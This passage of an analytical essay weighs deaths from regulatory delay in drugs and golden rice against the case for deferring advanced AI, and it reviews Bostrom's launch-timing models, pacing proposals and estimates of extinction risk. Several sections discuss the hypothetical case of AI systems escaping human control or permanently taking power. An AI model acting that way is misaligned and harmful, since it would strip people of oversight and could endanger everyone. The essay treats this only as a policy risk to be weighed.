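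Counting from 2002 assumes that golden rice was ready to approve by then. The first version, published in 2000, contained about 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (beta-carotene and related substances) per gram of rice, and a version with up to 23 times as much followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the new genes into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported that its test lines yielded less than local varieties. Two years later the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that golden rice was still not ready, and that there was little evidence that activists had delayed it. In 2017 Indian breeders reported that when they crossed one version into Swarna, a popular Indian rice, the plants were stunted and yielded poorly because the added genes had disrupted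 one of the plant's own.

Spread evenly over a decade, 1.4 million life-years is 140,000 a year. If the breeding would have taken eight of those ten years under any rules, regulators and opponents are responsible for only about 280,000 of the life-years lost.

Supporters of the crop reply that the rules slowed the breeding. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that regulation of genetically modified crops had delayed it by more than a decade. He had a point, since researchers needed permission for field trials. Regulators also assess each insertion of genes separately, at great expense, so developers had to commit to a few versions early. The version that failed in Swarna had been one of their leading candidates. Lighter rules might have let them try more versions at once, but nobody can say how many years that would have saved.

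The benefit is uncertain as well. Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated in 2006 that golden rice could reduce the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India by anything from 9 to 59 percent, depending on how many people ate it and how much vitamin A they absorbed. Other remedies exist too. Stone has noted that the Philippines roughly halved the rate of deficiency among children with conventional nutrition programmes. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, trustworthy information and confidence that shops would stock the rice were the strongest influences on whether people meant to eat it, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). (ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology.)

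Responsibility for the more recent delay in the Philippines is easier to assign. The government's Bureau of Plant Industry issued a permit for commercial growing in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the state institute that developed the local variety. In October 2022, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court to intervene. On 17 April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for a pest-resistant eggplant, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, as Bautista reported in the *Inquirer*. The ban lasts until the government submits proof of safety and legal compliance, according to the Daily Tribune's *DA no comment on CA's GMO verdict* (2024).

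The court modified its decision that August but kept the ban, the Inquirer reported. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the ban was still in force and the appeal undecided, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (June 2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings on the two crops but gives no dates or outcomes, and may be referring to earlier stages of the cases.

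In April 2026, Philippine regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, for commercial growing. The obstacle to golden rice is therefore the court, not a general refusal by regulators. MASIPAG wants the new rice suspended too. It argues that malnutrition comes from poverty, low wages and high prices, and that farmers would become dependent on seed owned by corporations.

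As with drugs, how much time the Philippine regulators themselves add depends on what one counts. Speakers at a seminar described in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) said the standard evaluation takes 35 to 40 working days and the whole safety assessment takes 10 to 14 years.

AgWeb's *Golden Rice is a Golden Opportunity Worth Fighting For*, an opinion article, calls the ruling "the equivalent of a death sentence for thousands of kids". The country's national science academy, NAST PHL, made a more careful claim in *766 more National Scientists, Academicians and top scientists signed* (2024), saying that the court was needlessly delaying an overdue innovation. The court did stop the planting, so the academy's claim about delay is well founded. A claim of thousands of deaths also requires an estimate of how many deficient children would have eaten the rice by now, and the article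 offers none.

### Who made the estimates

Many of the best-known estimates of deaths from delay come from organisations that favour less regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute published Kazman's, and the Cato Institute's journal published Gieringer's. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, published the books by Peltzman and by Wardell and Lasagna. Lasagna also founded a drug-development research centre that drug companies have helped to fund.

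Several of the economists also know one another's work well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Mulligan thanks Peltzman, Philipson and Tabarrok for discussions. He also credits Philipson's study of user fees with influencing deregulation under George W. Bush and later under Donald Trump, when Philipson worked in the White House. Mulligan's study received money from a University of Chicago initiative on choice and competition in healthcare.

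The FDA's defenders had interests too. According to Seidman, the staff of the Senate subcommittee that questioned Peltzman in 1973 saw its hearings as a chance to refute critics of the 1962 law. One congressman told another researcher that politicians take a general position first and then use scientists' testimony "as ammunition".

But people sometimes reached conclusions that were awkward for their own side. In September 1974 Wardell told senators that the FDA had "improved markedly" over the previous two and a half years. At the same hearings Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing no worthwhile drugs. David Graham, who made the highest estimates of the harm from Vioxx, worked for the FDA, which had approved it. A journal of the American Enterprise Institute published Seidman's essay, which found the evidence on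 the 1962 law inconclusive.

Readers can often predict from an author's affiliation which error the author will count, but they can't reliably predict how large the estimate will be. Cato published both the lowest and the highest estimates for beta blockers, Gieringer's 4,000 and Lasagna's 119,000. Readers learn more from an estimate's starting date and assumed number of patients than from its publisher.

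### Setting the standard of proof in advance

Instead of counting past deaths, a regulator could ask before each trial how much evidence to demand. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, answer this with Bayesian decision analysis, which weighs each possible mistake by its probability and by the harm it would do. For each disease they look for the size of trial and the standard of proof that minimise expected harm:

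expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it anyway × patients × harm from side effects) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it anyway × patients × harm from the disease) + harm during the trial

The last term covers trial patients who take a useless drug with side effects, and everyone who has to wait for a drug that works. A larger trial makes both kinds of mistake rarer but lengthens the wait.

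The 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo, an earlier version of the study, shows where the numbers come from. They measure harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). The harm from a disease is the number of deaths plus the years people live with disability, divided by the number of people who have the disease or die of it. This comes to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They use 0.07 for the side effects of every drug. By this measure, rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug that works is about ten times as bad as approving one that doesn't, but for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad.

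Trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass. The best chance according to the model varies widely.

| Disease | Harm per patient | Patients in each group | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

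The published version gives similar ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

Tabarrok praised the working paper in the FEE article in which he called the FDA far too conservative, but the paper's results only partly support that view. The usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the paper and too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease and account for about three quarters of all the cases. Montazerhodjat and Lo write that it is "uninformed and vacuous" to call the FDA too strict or too lenient without specifying the disease.

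Even the finding that the FDA is lenient is doubtful, because the agency has traditionally asked for two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both only once in 1,600 attempts (0.025 × 0.025), a much stricter standard than the model recommends even for prostate cancer.

The results are also sensitive to the assumed chance that a drug works, which the model sets at 50 percent for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this assumption to 60 percent for pancreatic cancer raises the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. By the same formula, lowering the assumption to 20 percent reduces the optimal chance to about 7 percent. The 20 percent assumption may be closer to the truth, since most late-stage trials in pancreatic cancer have failed.

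At 60 percent the formula gives an even stranger result. The recommended trial would cause harm equal to about 700 deaths, compared with about 635 if every drug were approved without a trial. This happens because the model assigns little harm to useless drugs. It leaves out their price and the possibility that patients will take them instead of something better.

It also assumes that an effective drug, if rejected, would have removed the whole burden of the disease, which few cancer drugs do. If a successful drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective one would fall to about 3.6 percent, close to the usual standard.

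Companies would also respond to a looser standard. If a useless drug had a 28 percent chance of passing one trial, a company that ran two and submitted the better result would succeed 48 percent of the time. More companies would then test weak candidates, and the share of tested drugs that work would fall, which would justify a stricter standard.

A single average for each disease hides large differences between patients. Most men with prostate cancer are in little immediate danger, but some are dying of it. UCLA Anderson Review describes another model for adjusting approval standards to patients' needs, so that seriously ill people who have run out of treatments could try drugs too risky for someone newly diagnosed. The FDA did something similar when it approved moricizine only for life-threatening heart rhythms.

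The Bayesian method is useful because officials must state these assumptions before they know which drugs will succeed. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors, companies and officials could advise on how much weight to give each error, while the FDA kept the final decision. (MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering supported their research, and at least one of them disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship.) The Philippine court went to the opposite extreme by demanding full scientific certainty, since regulators can be sure of never approving a bad product only if they reject every product.

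The FDA has begun to accept Bayesian methods more widely, but it has not adopted a different standard for each disease. The first approach its new guidance proposes is still to calibrate a trial to the usual rate of wrongful approval, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog.

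## Estimates of what it would cost to delay advanced AI

For advanced AI, several researchers have weighed the harm of acting too soon against the harm of waiting, much as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for drugs. They study deliberate deferral, which means postponing a technology or an irreversible decision in order to learn more first. A company might hold back a finished system while it runs more tests, or governments might agree to halt the training of more powerful ones. Supporters of deferral want time for research on keeping such systems under human control, because an AI much more capable than people could kill everyone if it pursued the wrong goals.

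Opponents of deferring advanced AI argue that people would die waiting for cures it would have found. These deaths would go unseen because, as with drugs that regulation kept from being developed, nobody can name the treatment that was missed.

### The case for speed

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company seeking to automate all work with AI, makes this argument on behalf of people alive today. He reasons that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be able to transform medicine. He concludes that people who put the chance of extinction below about 15 percent should prefer to speed up AI development, while those who put it above half have good reason to delay. He adds that many supporters of delay care more about the survival of the human species than about the people in it, since AIs that replaced us might build a civilisation of their own. Critics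 reply that nobody knows whether such a civilisation would contain anything of value.

Someone can believe in AI's medical benefits and still want to slow its development. The mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *Full speed ahead!* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay in 2024 about compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, to gain a year or two for safety research.

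About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch, each year of delay would account for 62 million deaths by the method Kazman used for streptokinase. But the world has about eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. On this count, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

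### Now or never

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, makes the comparison in years of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without superintelligence, most within a few decades.

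His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If a constant share *m* of people die each year, the average person has 1/*m* years left. Call the yearly death rate *m₀* without superintelligence and *m₁* after a successful launch, and the quality of life *q₀* before and *q₁* after. Never launching gives each person *q₀*/*m₀* years of life, adjusted for quality. Launching now gives *q₁*/*m₁* years if it succeeds and none if it kills everyone, which has probability *x*. Launching is better on average when

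(1 − *x*) × *q₁*/*m₁* > *q₀*/*m₀*

which rearranges to

*x* < 1 − (*q₀* × *m₁*) ÷ (*q₁* × *m₀*)

The average person now has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, and the average person would live another 1,400 years. Assuming no change in quality of life, launching advanced AI raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

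| Years left after success | Same quality of life | Twice the quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |

*Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching.*

The 97 percent limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one today. If each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years at today's value, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44 percent.

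### How long to wait

Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom next asks when to launch. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

Suppose the risk is now *P* and research is reducing it at a rate *r*. Over a short wait, a share *r* × *P* of the population gains, because the launch will no longer kill them. A share *m₀* dies of ordinary causes, and of these people a fraction 1 − *P* would have survived an immediate launch. Everyone else gets a little more ordinary life, which is worth *m₁* when measured against a life of 1,400 years. The gains and losses balance when

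*r* × *P* = *m₀* × (1 − *P*) − *m₁*

so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*)

If the risk is already below that level, waiting only costs lives. The table applies this formula to a range of cases.

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
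| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| *Risk at which to launch* | *69%* | *32%* | *19%* | *3%* | *1%* |

*Best wait in years.*

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If launching now has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 1 percent of its current value each year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it drops below 2 percent within 18 months, and waiting longer can reduce it only slightly. Intermediate rates favour the longest waits. At 5 percent a year, waiting 8.8 years raises average remaining life from 700 to 774 years, although the launch still has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone.

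Other assumptions make this date earlier or later. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the 8.8-year wait to about 15 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to about six years. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and allowing for this caution lengthens most waits somewhat.

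The death rate during the wait matters at least as much. A constant rate of 1 in 40 implies that 200 million people die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. The death rate of people now alive is about 0.8 percent, and it will rise as they age. At that starting rate, with the risk falling by 5 percent a year, waiting is better under the formula whenever the risk is above about 12 percent, rather than 32 percent. A 20 percent risk is therefore high enough to favour waiting at the actual death rate, but not at the rate used in the table.

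The best date also differs from person to person. With the same rate of safety progress, someone with nine years left to live should accept a risk of up to 68 percent to avoid waiting, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 23 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, would make the best date earlier.

### A short pause at the end

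Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow after some months, once they have solved the easier problems.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, researchers halve it in six months, and it then falls by only 5 percent a year. The six-month pause removes 10 percentage points of risk, while about 1.25 percent of people die at the model's death rate. Another year would remove only half a point, while over 2 percent of people would lose the chance of a long life. Even at the actual death rate, slightly more people would lose that chance during the extra year than the lower risk would be expected to save. In these models, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

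In some scenarios it is even worth speeding up development to reach this productive period sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than setting a fixed date. In another version of the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. A system with an 80 percent risk passes one test in five, so repeated passes are good evidence against a risk that high. The same tests barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, since those systems pass 90 and 80 percent of the time, respectively. The best plan is to launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are not.

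A late pause requires somebody able and willing to stop when launching is most tempting. The leading company could pause until its competitors caught up, but Bostrom puts such leads at a few months. A government ban could last longer but could go wrong in more ways. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the ban, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once it ended. The ban might also become permanent. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

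### Whose lives count

All these results count only people alive today. If future generations matter too, as Bostrom assumed in his earlier work, extinction is far worse and longer waits become worthwhile. In reply to critics, he has argued that the narrower view is worth studying as one part of a complete ethics, and that governments do much more for their current citizens than for people in the distant future.

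Counting only people alive today does not fully answer the objection, because many of them want humanity to continue after they die. The models include years and quality of life but not that wish. In the paper's analysis of people who care about their relatives, concern for children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels concern for ageing parents, but the analysis leaves out concern for people not yet born. Häggström thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

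Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. The first model therefore gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. One reader argued that almost everyone would find the second case monstrous, and that the first is worse because nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not whether it is acceptable, and that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from letting technology advance. This is a reasonable defence of the first model, but the timing model also treats a launch at 32 percent risk as no worse than one that is certain to kill 2.6 billion people.

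### What if the cures never come?

The figure of 1,400 years is an assumption about what medicine could achieve, and no drug has come close to it. If superintelligence has only a one in ten chance of delivering lives that long, and people otherwise keep their 40 years, a successful launch gives an average of 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model then falls from 97 to 77 percent, or to 25 percent if the chance is one in a hundred.

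The models also assume that death rates drop as soon as the launch succeeds. New treatments would first need trials and factories, and Bostrom himself expects this to slow medical advances from AI systems just short of superintelligence. This lag affects the results less than the size of the gain does. If the treatments arrive ten years after the launch, the limit in the now-or-never model falls only from 97 to 96 percent, because most people would still be alive to receive them.

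If narrower AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, a much longer wait for superintelligence could be justified. For example, if everyone became confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, they would expect fewer deaths from ageing during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than during a ten-year wait today.

### Imposing the risk on everyone

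In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström asks who has the right to take such a gamble. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would stop almost any large project. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Supporters of faster development could answer that a pause would also cause deaths among people who never agreed to it, especially the old and the sick. That is a good reason to include them in the decision, but it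 does not justify a company deciding alone.

He also warns that acceptable risks can add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for advanced AI. If companies applied that limit to each new model separately, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. This problem does not arise in Bostrom's models, which treat the launch as a single event.

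### Models that accept almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner choosing whether to develop AI that would raise economic growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year but might cause immediate extinction. In the paper's main case, the planner should develop it only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

The benefit in their model is higher consumption, with no allowance for longer lives. Its value depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less useful, which economists describe with a measure of risk aversion. When this is 1.5, as in the main case, the value of a year of life is

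2 × (1 − 1/√*C*)

where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum at which life is worth no more than death. Someone at four times the minimum has a value of 1, and someone at 100 times has 1.8. Nobody can ever reach 2, so growth has little left to offer people who are already rich. When risk aversion is 1, the value keeps rising without limit, and the planner accepts much more risk.

The results also depend on that minimum. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much, which suggests that Growiec and Prettner measured consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar a year. With a minimum that low, people already enjoy 99.5 percent of the greatest possible value, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above half a percent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a minimum of $1,000 a year.

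| Risk aversion | Published limit | Limit with a $1,000 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

*Highest extinction risk the planner would accept, with future well-being discounted at 3 percent a year.*

A limit of 9 percent is still far below Bostrom's 97 percent, but it is 32 times the published limit. Cures would raise the limit further, and Growiec and Prettner accept that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive. Their case for spending on safety depends less on risk aversion. Even at a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

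### What one pacing rule would cost

Most proposals to slow AI down would delay it for a limited time rather than ban it permanently. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates what customers would lose under one such proposal. He takes his scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In that scenario, a company moving at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control.

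The rule limits the danger in any month to about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. It also allows no stage of development to arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. To meet both limits, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

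Customers get nothing until development finishes after 30 months, so they lose all the services they would have had in the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value, because most of it comes later, when the AI is better and computing power has grown. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent.

Gan does not convert lost services into lives, but the earlier calculation allows a rough comparison. A year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths. If losing control of AI meant that everyone died, cutting that risk from 75 to 8 percent would save 5.4 billion lives on average. The same proportional cut from a starting risk of 5 percent would still save about 360 million.

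That comparison depends on safety research working. To meet the monthly limit, research must reduce the danger of the final system 57-fold, which means halving it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the full reduction takes about 17 of the 30 available months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no rule can satisfy both promises. If research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk, because the company operates each dangerous system for longer. In that case, one rule that restricts the computing power used for development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

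His results also complicate the case for pausing late. In the basic scenario, a year's pause does the most good at the very start, because early safety research protects every later system. The best time to start moves to the ninth month only if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful.

### Measurements and judgments

Few of the numbers in these models come from measurement.

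| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths today | 170,000 a day | Population statistics |
| Life after a successful launch | 1,400 years | Death rate of healthy young adults, applied to everyone |
| Yearly fall in risk | Many values tried | Assumption |
| Growth with advanced AI | 30% a year | Past growth in computing power |
| Risk aversion | 0.7 to 2 | Studies of individuals, applied to extinction |
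| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Danger removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments |

The last two entries are closely linked. The AI Futures Project judged that strict safety checks would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan worked out how productive research would have to be for a year's pause to achieve the same reduction. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. A group of forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AI taking over by 2100, and in surveys the typical AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent.

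In his model, a lower starting risk does not change how productive safety research must be, because he lowers the monthly limit in proportion. But better evidence about that productivity would change how much customers lose. The 13 percent loss applies if the regulator knows only that research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. If the regulator could show that research is at least as productive as assumed, a pause of seven and a half months would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent of five years' services.

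## What the drug and energy evidence says about deferring AI

Nobody has measured the losses that delaying advanced AI would cause, so people on both sides of the argument turn to drugs and nuclear power for guidance. Some features of those cases also apply to AI, but several of the most important do not.

### What carries over

Delay harms people whatever the technology. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown means that more people will die shortly before a cure for their disease arrives.

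Delay also does more harm when the benefit is larger. By Kazman's figures, each day without streptokinase led to about 30 preventable deaths in the United States. If AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, each day without it would lead to 17,000 preventable deaths worldwide.

It is less clear that officials would overlook the people harmed by delaying AI. Carpenter found that the FDA moved faster on diseases with rich patient organisations, and AI's advocates are richer than any patient organisation. AI companies lose money while they wait, and they can complain to Congress. Future patients have no organisation, but their interests on this question largely match the companies'.

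The uneven blame that regulators face carries over to AI when the harm is limited. An official who approves a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital will face hearings, while one who holds back a model that would have found a new antibiotic probably won't. But if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame the official. Fear of blame may therefore make officials too cautious about visible, limited harms without giving them any extra reason to guard against extinction.

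### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Drugs | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a wrongful approval | Patients who take the drug | People near the plant or downwind | Possibly everyone |
| Remedy | Withdraw the drug | Close the plant, evacuate the area | None once humans lose control |
| Comparison available | Countries that approved sooner | Places that kept their reactors | None |
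| Evidence of benefit | Trials | Estimated deaths from coal and gas | Forecasts |
| If other countries go ahead | Those who wait learn from them | Those who wait learn from them | Those who wait share the danger |

Klein and Tabarrok defend quick approval partly by arguing that bad drugs lead to complaints and lawsuits, and then come off the market. This does not help if the first serious mistake cannot be corrected. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, cyberattacks or AI-designed biological weapons, but not AI systems able to take power from people permanently. The drug cases are a reasonable guide to many of the survivable harms, but a poor guide to a permanent loss of power.

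Scher and colleagues also argue that accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction would be inconsistent with how governments treat other risks. The nuclear industry, for example, guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison weakens their case, because some of the caution about nuclear power probably caused deaths by keeping coal plants running. The size of the risk is a better argument, since a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

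Wardell and Lasagna could compare Britain with the United States because a drug sold in one country did not affect patients in the other. With superintelligence, people in the countries that waited would die too if another country's system escaped control, and they could probably use its cures if it worked. Researchers could still compare countries that regulate ordinary AI products differently, but they would learn little about the largest benefits or dangers.

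The best estimates of deaths from delay started with an existing product whose effect had been measured in a trial. The cures Amodei expects from AI are closer to the drugs that Peltzman estimated were never developed. The danger from superintelligence is also a forecast, and it can't be checked against experience because no one has built one yet. Engineers can check their estimates of reactor accidents against 20,000 reactor-years of operation.

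Falling behind a foreign rival could also be more dangerous in AI than in medicine. An American drug company waiting for the FDA may lose sales to a foreign rival, but the rival's pill doesn't endanger the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and the technology they could steal would be less advanced. Evidence from drugs and energy can't settle this disagreement.

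The case for waiting is stronger for AI than for drugs in one respect. A drug's side effects are fixed once chemists have made the molecule, so a trial can only reveal them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the chance of an AI disaster depends, by contrast, on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Time spent on AI safety could therefore make the product safer as well as reveal whether it is safe. The size of that benefit is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice can make the risk very small.

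### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

Amodei's second essay, published in November 2026, outlines an American law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace the most advanced development more generally. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks that it is infeasible, that AI has great benefits, and that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

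The speed limit would bar a company that had trained a much more capable model from using it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version itself. It has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

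About 170,000 people die every day, so 10 to 15 million die during a wait of 60 to 90 days. A model that finished training last week could have saved very few of them, because any treatment it discovered would still need trials and factories. The wait instead harms people who die years later, shortly before a delayed treatment becomes available, and only if it would have worked for them. The company could also give the new model to biologists immediately, since the rule covers only research on better AI.

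On the other hand, the rule would apply to each new AI model, so the delays could add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They estimated that if six generations of AI remained before superintelligence, a 60-day wait for each would delay it by 126 days rather than 360, because researchers would keep working with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates agree largely because they come from the same model.

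The loss of life then depends on two unknowns:

extra deaths = 170,000 × days by which treatments arrive late × share of deaths they would prevent

As with streptokinase, this is the total loss, not the loss per year. The last column of the table uses the earlier figure of 80 million expected deaths per percentage point of extinction risk.

| Share of deaths prevented | Treatments late by | Extra deaths | Fall in extinction risk needed to offset them |
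|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 126 days | 19 million | 0.24 points |
| 25% | 60 days | 2.6 million | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 10 days | 170,000 | 0.002 points |

In the first row, medical advances have to wait for superintelligence, so patients wait for the full delay. In the second, trials and factories are the bottleneck for part of the time, so patients wait for only about half of the delay. In the third, biologists get most of what they need from models they can already use.

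If the risk of extinction is 10 percent and safety research reduces it by a twentieth of its value each year, waiting an extra 126 days would lower the risk by 0.18 percentage points, equivalent to saving 14 million lives. That is fewer lives than the wait would lose in the first row, but far more than it would lose in the other two. If research reduced the risk twice as fast, waiting would save more lives than it lost in all three rows.

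Several critics think the proposal is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day version to a driver in thick fog near a cliff slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an international agreement, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. If these critics are right that the proposal would hardly slow AI, it would also hardly delay cures.

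Scher and colleagues propose a longer halt, an international ban on developing superintelligence that could last for decades. If superintelligence would prevent a quarter of the deaths that ordinary medicine and permitted AI could not, then during a 20-year halt about 310 million people would die who could have been saved (62 million deaths a year × 0.25 × 20 years). To offset those deaths, the halt would have to reduce extinction risk by almost four percentage points, which is possible if the risk is 10 percent but not if it is 2 percent.

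### An FDA for AI

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, called for AI companies to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before they release it (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he pointed out that a drug company has to convince the FDA first, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and said AI should face at least that much. Critics of the FDA would say this cost keeps some drugs from reaching patients. The largest AI companies could afford a similar cost, but it might stop smaller ones from developing specialised models for medicine unless the rule exempted them.

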